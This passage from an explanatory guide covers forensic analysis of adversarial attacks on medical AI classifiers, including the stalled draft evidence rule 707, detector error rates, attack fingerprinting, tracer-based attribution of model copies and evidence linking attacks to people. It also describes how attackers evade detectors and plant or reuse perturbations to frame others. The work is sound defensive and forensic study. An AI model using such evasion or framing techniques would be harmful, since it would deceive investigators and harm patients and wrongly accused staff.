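On 7 May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to move proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 forward. Its revised text would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years.

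The committee heard from technology experts on 15 October, and the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the results of ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The revised draft defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A detector that uses a neural network trained to recognise adversarial scans easily fits this definition, but it is less clear whether a detector that is just a short program for smoothing a scan and comparing two outputs does.

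By early November, the project was close to being shelved. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, reported concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. The rule therefore has no legal force, and an investigator who testifies as an expert must satisfy Rule 702 regardless.

The draft's explanatory note is still a useful guide to the questions a judge may ask. Under the note, courts should consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. For the March recommendation, validation on photographs of animals and vehicles would be weak evidence of that. Courts should also consider whether the training data represent the population involved, what records the system keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have access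 to it.

### Why a published error rate may not apply

A detector's two error rates can change a lot when the attacks, the model or the set of clean inputs changes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes a detector that was trained on FGSM samples and failed to detect samples from JSMA, an attack that changes only a few input values.

The comparison by Chen and colleagues contains many such differences. ANR, one of the five older detectors, works much like feature squeezing. On one classifier of small photographs, it flagged 7.6% of ordinary images, 83% of PGD samples and 26% of samples from the boundary attack. With that false positive rate and a 5% prior probability of an attack, a flag would raise the probability to 37% if the attacker would have used PGD, but only to 15% if they would have used the boundary attack. The investigator usually doesn't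 know which attack to assume.

The false positive rate is also unstable. Another detector, NNIF, flagged 1% of ordinary small photographs and 24% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, although the classifiers for the two sets had the same basic design. On one network, a third detector, LID, flagged 49% of ordinary traffic signs and 51% of the samples from one black-box attack, so a flag was almost no evidence of that attack.

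A negative result has the same weakness. In one test by Bahat and colleagues, the mirror-image detector missed 2% of the samples from an attacker who didn't know about it, at a false positive rate of 1%, but missed all of the samples from an attacker who did. Changing one setting reduced this to 53% and forced the attacker to perturb the inputs much more. If the detector misses 2% of attacks, a negative result lowers a 5% prior probability of an attack to about 0.1%. If it misses 53%, the probability falls only to 2.7%, and if it misses everything, a negative result is no evidence against an attack.

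An expert can deal with this by reporting a separate detection rate for each plausible attack, and separate false positive rates for ordinary inputs, natural errors and compressed copies. If the probability of an attack ranges from 6% to 70% depending on which rates apply, the court should hear the whole range and the reasons for it, because the 70% figure alone would hide how much the result depends on the choice of rates.

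## Identifying the attack method and its source

If the investigator concludes that somebody altered the logged brain scan, the hospital will want to know which algorithm computed the perturbation, which model the algorithm ran against, and who ran it. The answer to one of these questions rarely settles another. For instance, clear signs of PGD in the scan don't show who ran PGD or which model it attacked.

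### Which algorithm made the perturbation

An attack algorithm is much easier to identify from the perturbation than from the altered photograph. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) attacked photographs in 17 ways, using four attacks with four budgets each and one patch attack. A network trained on the true perturbations identified the attack and budget 99.4% of the time, compared with 54.8% for a network trained on the altered photographs.

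An investigator who has the original scan can subtract it from the logged scan to get the true perturbation. Otherwise, the investigator has to estimate it. Nicholson and Emanuele compressed each altered photograph as a JPEG, which removes much of the perturbation, and subtracted the result from the uncompressed version. With these estimates, their network's accuracy was 85.1%. It fell to 72.1% when they added four more perturbation budgets for one of the attacks, because the network confused budgets that were close together. If the logged scan is already a JPEG, compressing it again with the same settings changes very little, so this method would recover almost none of the perturbation.

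A trained network can give a better estimate of the perturbation. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, trained one to recover the original image from an attacked one, then subtracted its output from the attacked image to estimate the perturbation. They checked whether the classifier gave the recovered image the same label as the original, and whether adding the estimated perturbation to the original reproduced the attacked image's label. A network trained only to match pixels passed the first check on 42.8% of images. Training it to preserve the labels as well raised this to 85.7%.

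The table shows how the improved network did on attacks that were not in its training data.

| Attack | Cleaned image gets the original's label | Estimated perturbation reproduces the attacked image's label |
|---|---|---|
| The three attacks used in training | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| AutoAttack | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Feature Attack, which imitates another image's activations | 93.3% | 63.5% |
| Wasserstein attack, which moves brightness between pixels | 97.5% | 37.5% |
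| Attack designed with knowledge of the network | 36.3% | 57.1% |

The good result on AutoAttack is unsurprising because AutoAttack is closely related to PGD, which was in the training data. The Wasserstein row is more worrying for an investigator because the cleaned images nearly always got the right label, but most of the estimated perturbations did not have the same effect as the real ones. A correct label on the cleaned scan is therefore weak evidence that the estimated perturbation is accurate.

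Attacking the altered image until the right label returns is also an unreliable way to recover the original perturbation. Gong and colleagues tried this with PGD, assuming that the investigator knew the true class, the model and the perturbation budget. The right label returned for 83% to nearly 100% of images, depending on the settings. But the estimated perturbations reproduced the attacked image's label only 5% to 7% of the time, and the "restored" images were on average further from the originals than the attacked images were.

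### Matching the change to a candidate attack

Yan, Kim and Raich (2023), in *Forensics for Adversarial Machine Learning through Attack Mapping Identification*, treat an attack as a mapping, a rule that turns each original input into an altered one. The investigator starts with a set of altered inputs and a list of candidate attacks. The method estimates the original inputs and uses these estimates to identify the candidate that best explains the change. Yan and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with 12 candidate attacks that had different goals and limits. Because it works on a set of inputs, it suits a batch of suspicious records from one account better than a single scan.

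Gong and colleagues match a single image to an attack in a similar way. They run each candidate attack on the cleaned image and compare the resulting perturbation with the estimated one using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations point in the same direction.

The simplified surgery classifier can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the logged record is (0.39, 0.47, 0.16, 0.07), and the investigator estimates that the original was the example patient, (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1). The estimated perturbation is (−0.11, 0.07, −0.04, −0.03), which changes the recommendation from surgery to observation. Its cosine similarity is 0.90 with FGSM's perturbation and 0.999 with DeepFool's, so DeepFool is the better match.

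However, the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner also looks for the smallest L2 perturbation, and on this linear classifier it would find practically the same one. The investigator can say that the change resembles the output of an attack that minimises the L2 norm, but can't name the algorithm. *PRAT* studies how to identify both the exact attack and its family, and the family is often the more realistic goal.

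In *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021), Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues trained one system to estimate the perturbation and identify the attack. The system classified each input as clean or as one of five attacks, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| Information given to the system | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Altered image only | 57.5% | 59.4% |
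| Image and estimated perturbation | 94.2% | 85.5% |
| Image and true perturbation | 94.2% | 95.7% |

The system recognised some attacks much more reliably than others, which the averages don't show. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more varied pictures, it used estimated perturbations to recognise 99.9% of PGD samples but only 66.3% and 57.7% of samples from two versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

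These systems choose from a fixed list of attacks, so they will label an unknown attack as one on the list. Nicholson and Emanuele left unknown attacks to future work, and Souri and colleagues used the same five attacks for training and testing. An investigator can measure the problem by leaving one known attack out of training and recording how confidently the system mislabels it. If it labels 80% of the omitted attack's samples "PGD" with high confidence, a confident "PGD" label on the disputed scan is weak evidence that PGD was used.

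*NeuroTrace* (2026) records how activations in different layers depend on each other while a model processes an input. In experiments on images and malware, different attacks produced the same kind of disturbance, so these records are better suited to detecting adversarial inputs than to identifying the attack algorithm. Souri and colleagues did find differences between attacks inside the model, with DeepFool mostly affecting early layers and PGD later ones. However, they averaged over a whole test set, and the pattern may not be clear in a single scan.

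If the attacker queried the deployed model, the algorithm may be easier to identify from the order of the logged queries than from the finished sample. HopSkipJump, for example, sends bursts of queries that each make a tiny random change to the same input.

### Marking each copy before the attack

An attacker can prepare an adversarial sample using the deployed model, another customer's copy or a surrogate model. A vendor can make another customer's copy traceable, but must do so before the attack.

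Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, give every customer the same main classifier, C, with a different small network, Tᵢ, called a tracer. Copy i computes its scores as

Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α × Tᵢ(x)

where α controls the tracer's influence. The tracer is deliberately much easier to attack than the main classifier, so an attack on the copy tends to exploit the tracer and leave its mark in the perturbation. To make many tracers cheaply, the vendor trains one and puts its outputs in a different order for each customer.

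To trace a sample, the vendor does the following:

1. Run the sample through every copy.
2. For each copy, note the class with the highest score, which is probably the attacker's wrong answer, and the class with the second-highest score, which is probably the original one.
3. Subtract the tracer's output for the second class from its output for the first.
4. Name the copy with the largest difference as the likely source.

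If three hospitals' copies give differences of 0.2, 1.4 and −0.1, the second hospital's copy is the likely source.

With five copies and α = 0.15, tracing was correct for 90% to 98% of samples, depending on the network, the images and the attack. With α = 0.05, tracing accuracy fell as low as 70%. On CIFAR-10, it was above 96% with ten copies of one network. The tracers reduced ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point at these settings.

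These averages are too optimistic for the common case in which a sample made on one hospital's copy fools another's. Such a sample has transferred between copies, and most samples in the experiments didn't. In one test with HopSkipJump, Fang and colleagues correctly traced 97.3% of 1,000 samples. They traced all 892 that failed to transfer but only 81 of the 108 (75%) that transferred. With another attack, they correctly traced 94% of the transferred samples.

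The basic method also limits how many copies a vendor can make. A classifier with K classes allows K × (K − 1) copies, which is 90 for ten classes but only six for the surgery classifier's three, too few for a vendor with 30 hospitals. Fang and colleagues suggest scrambling the tracers' inputs to make more copies.

The tracing methods also assume that only one customer is malicious. When an attack used two copies together, tracing accuracy fell from 98% to 50%. Giving each copy a slightly different main classifier raised it to 97.5%. The tests used attacks that use only the model's output labels, so they don't measure how well tracing works against an attacker who has the weights.

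The rule in step 4 always selects a copy, even if the attacker used an unrelated surrogate. Before relying on a trace, the vendor should run samples made on outside models through the same procedure and set a minimum difference that few of them reach. The vendor also needs to have kept every tracer and a reliable record of which customer received which copy.

Other methods mark the copies differently. *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* (Cheng, Min and colleagues, 2023) uses random masks as watermarks, with one tracing method for when the original input is available and another for when it isn't. The "adversary" it identifies is a compromised copy. An earlier system, *Sitatapatra* (2019), gives each model a different secret key. In its experiment, tracing samples to keys worked better for attacks that made large, coarse changes.

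### Inferring the model from the perturbation

Without marked copies, the perturbation may still reveal something about the network used to produce it. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, trained a small network to infer a model's properties from adversarial samples. They generated the samples by attacking 135 models that differed in architecture, kernel size (the size of the filters that scan the image), activation function, and sparsity (the share of weights set to zero).

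The next table gives the average accuracy for the last three properties on CIFAR-10, with the architecture fixed. Each property had three possible values, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

| Attack | From the altered image | From the estimated perturbation | From the true perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.8% | 94.2% | 96.9% |
| PGD, L-infinity | 66.6% | 83.2% | 95.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 35.4% | 64.5% | 96.7% |
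| NES, which estimates gradients from queries | 40.8% | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| Square | 38.9% | 44.1% | 44.4% |

The Square attack doesn't use gradients, so its perturbations contain little information about the model. For Carlini-Wagner attacks, recovering the original image makes identification far more accurate, because using the altered image alone is hardly better than guessing.

To use this method, the investigator usually needs to know roughly which algorithm made the sample. Yao and colleagues found that a network trained on one L-infinity attack worked reasonably well on others of that kind, but poorly on L2 or query-based attacks. Training on four attacks together helped with every kind except Square. An investigator who misidentifies the algorithm may therefore infer the wrong model properties.

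Samples made on a surrogate model can also be hard to trace. Yao and colleagues could often identify the properties of the source model even when the sample was meant for another model, but the samples that transferred most easily were the hardest to trace. For instance, models with different sparsity had similar gradients, so attacks transferred easily between them and the network often confused the models.

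Even a perfect answer would describe only a type of model, such as a network with small filters and a common activation function, and thousands of public models may fit that description. The result is more useful for ruling models out. If the hospital's network uses one activation function and the perturbation strongly suggests another, the attacker probably used a surrogate model, and the investigator should look for it on suspects' computers.

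### Who ran the attack

Anyone can download the common attack algorithms and many trained models, so identifying which ones the attacker used may exclude few suspects. Tracing the attack to one hospital's copy of a model narrows the search more, but if 40 employees can use that copy, all 40 remain suspects, along with anyone who used their accounts or broke into the system.

*Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) calls attribution to the responsible group a critical step in holding attackers accountable. Its experiments, however, distinguish attack algorithms, models and settings, which are properties of the tools. It also cites earlier cyberattack research arguing that an attack's sophistication doesn't necessarily point to a particular actor. A novice can run a sophisticated attack from a software library, and an expert can use a simple one.

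*TracLLM* (2025) looks for the passages in a language model's input that led to a wrong answer. Tracing has the same limit for text, since finding a malicious sentence in a shared document doesn't show who put it there, though the document's edit history may.

The investigator needs conventional evidence to get from a tool to a person.

| Evidence | What it connects | What the investigator still has to rule out |
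|---|---|---|
| Login and upload records | The scan to an account | A shared or stolen password |
| Attack code and unfinished images on a laptop | The attack to a device | Another user, or an intruder with remote access |
| A file with the same hash as the logged scan | The exact input to a device | That the owner received the file from somebody else |
| A copy of the vendor's model | The device to a possible source model | Authorised testing |
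| Messages, payments and building access records | The account or device to a person and a motive | An innocent explanation |

Watermarks can help identify where the model file came from. *RandMark* (2026) embeds a user-specific message in a large image model so that the model's owner can later test whether a suspect model is a copy. A match would connect the file on the laptop to the vendor's model, but wouldn't show that anyone used the file to make the scan.

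If the laptop holds the original scan, the attack code, its settings and the random seed, the investigator can rerun the code on the recovered model and compare the result with the logged scan. An identical perturbation would be very strong evidence that this code and model produced it. Small differences could come from the hardware. The investigator would still have to show who was using the laptop and that the files were there before the incident.

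### Perturbations planted to mislead

Someone may also plant a perturbation to mislead the investigation. An attacker could use another hospital's copy of the model so that the trace leads there. A vendor whose model made a natural error could add a perturbation to the logged scan afterwards and blame an attack.

Gong and colleagues recovered estimates of the perturbations produced by PGD attacks on one network, and these estimates fooled four other networks on 77.5% to 90% of images. Someone who obtains an adversarial image might therefore reuse another person's perturbation, along with any traces of the algorithm and model used to create it. The experiment doesn't show how well those traces would survive on a different image.

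If somebody altered the stored scan after the decision, running it through the classifier again may reveal the change, because the new scores may differ from the logged ones even if the recommendation is the same. A careful forger would change the logged scores too, so the investigator also needs a copy or hash of the scan kept outside the suspect's control.

If the perturbation was already there when the scan reached the model, replay will match the log and can't reveal an attempt to frame someone. Suppose the trace points to hospital B, but the upload came through an account at hospital C and hospital B has no record of using its copy that week. Hospital B's copy may still be the source, perhaps because somebody stole it, but the trace alone would be a poor reason to accuse its staff. The investigator should find out who could have obtained that copy and who had access to the account, and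 look for a device or person that connects the two.
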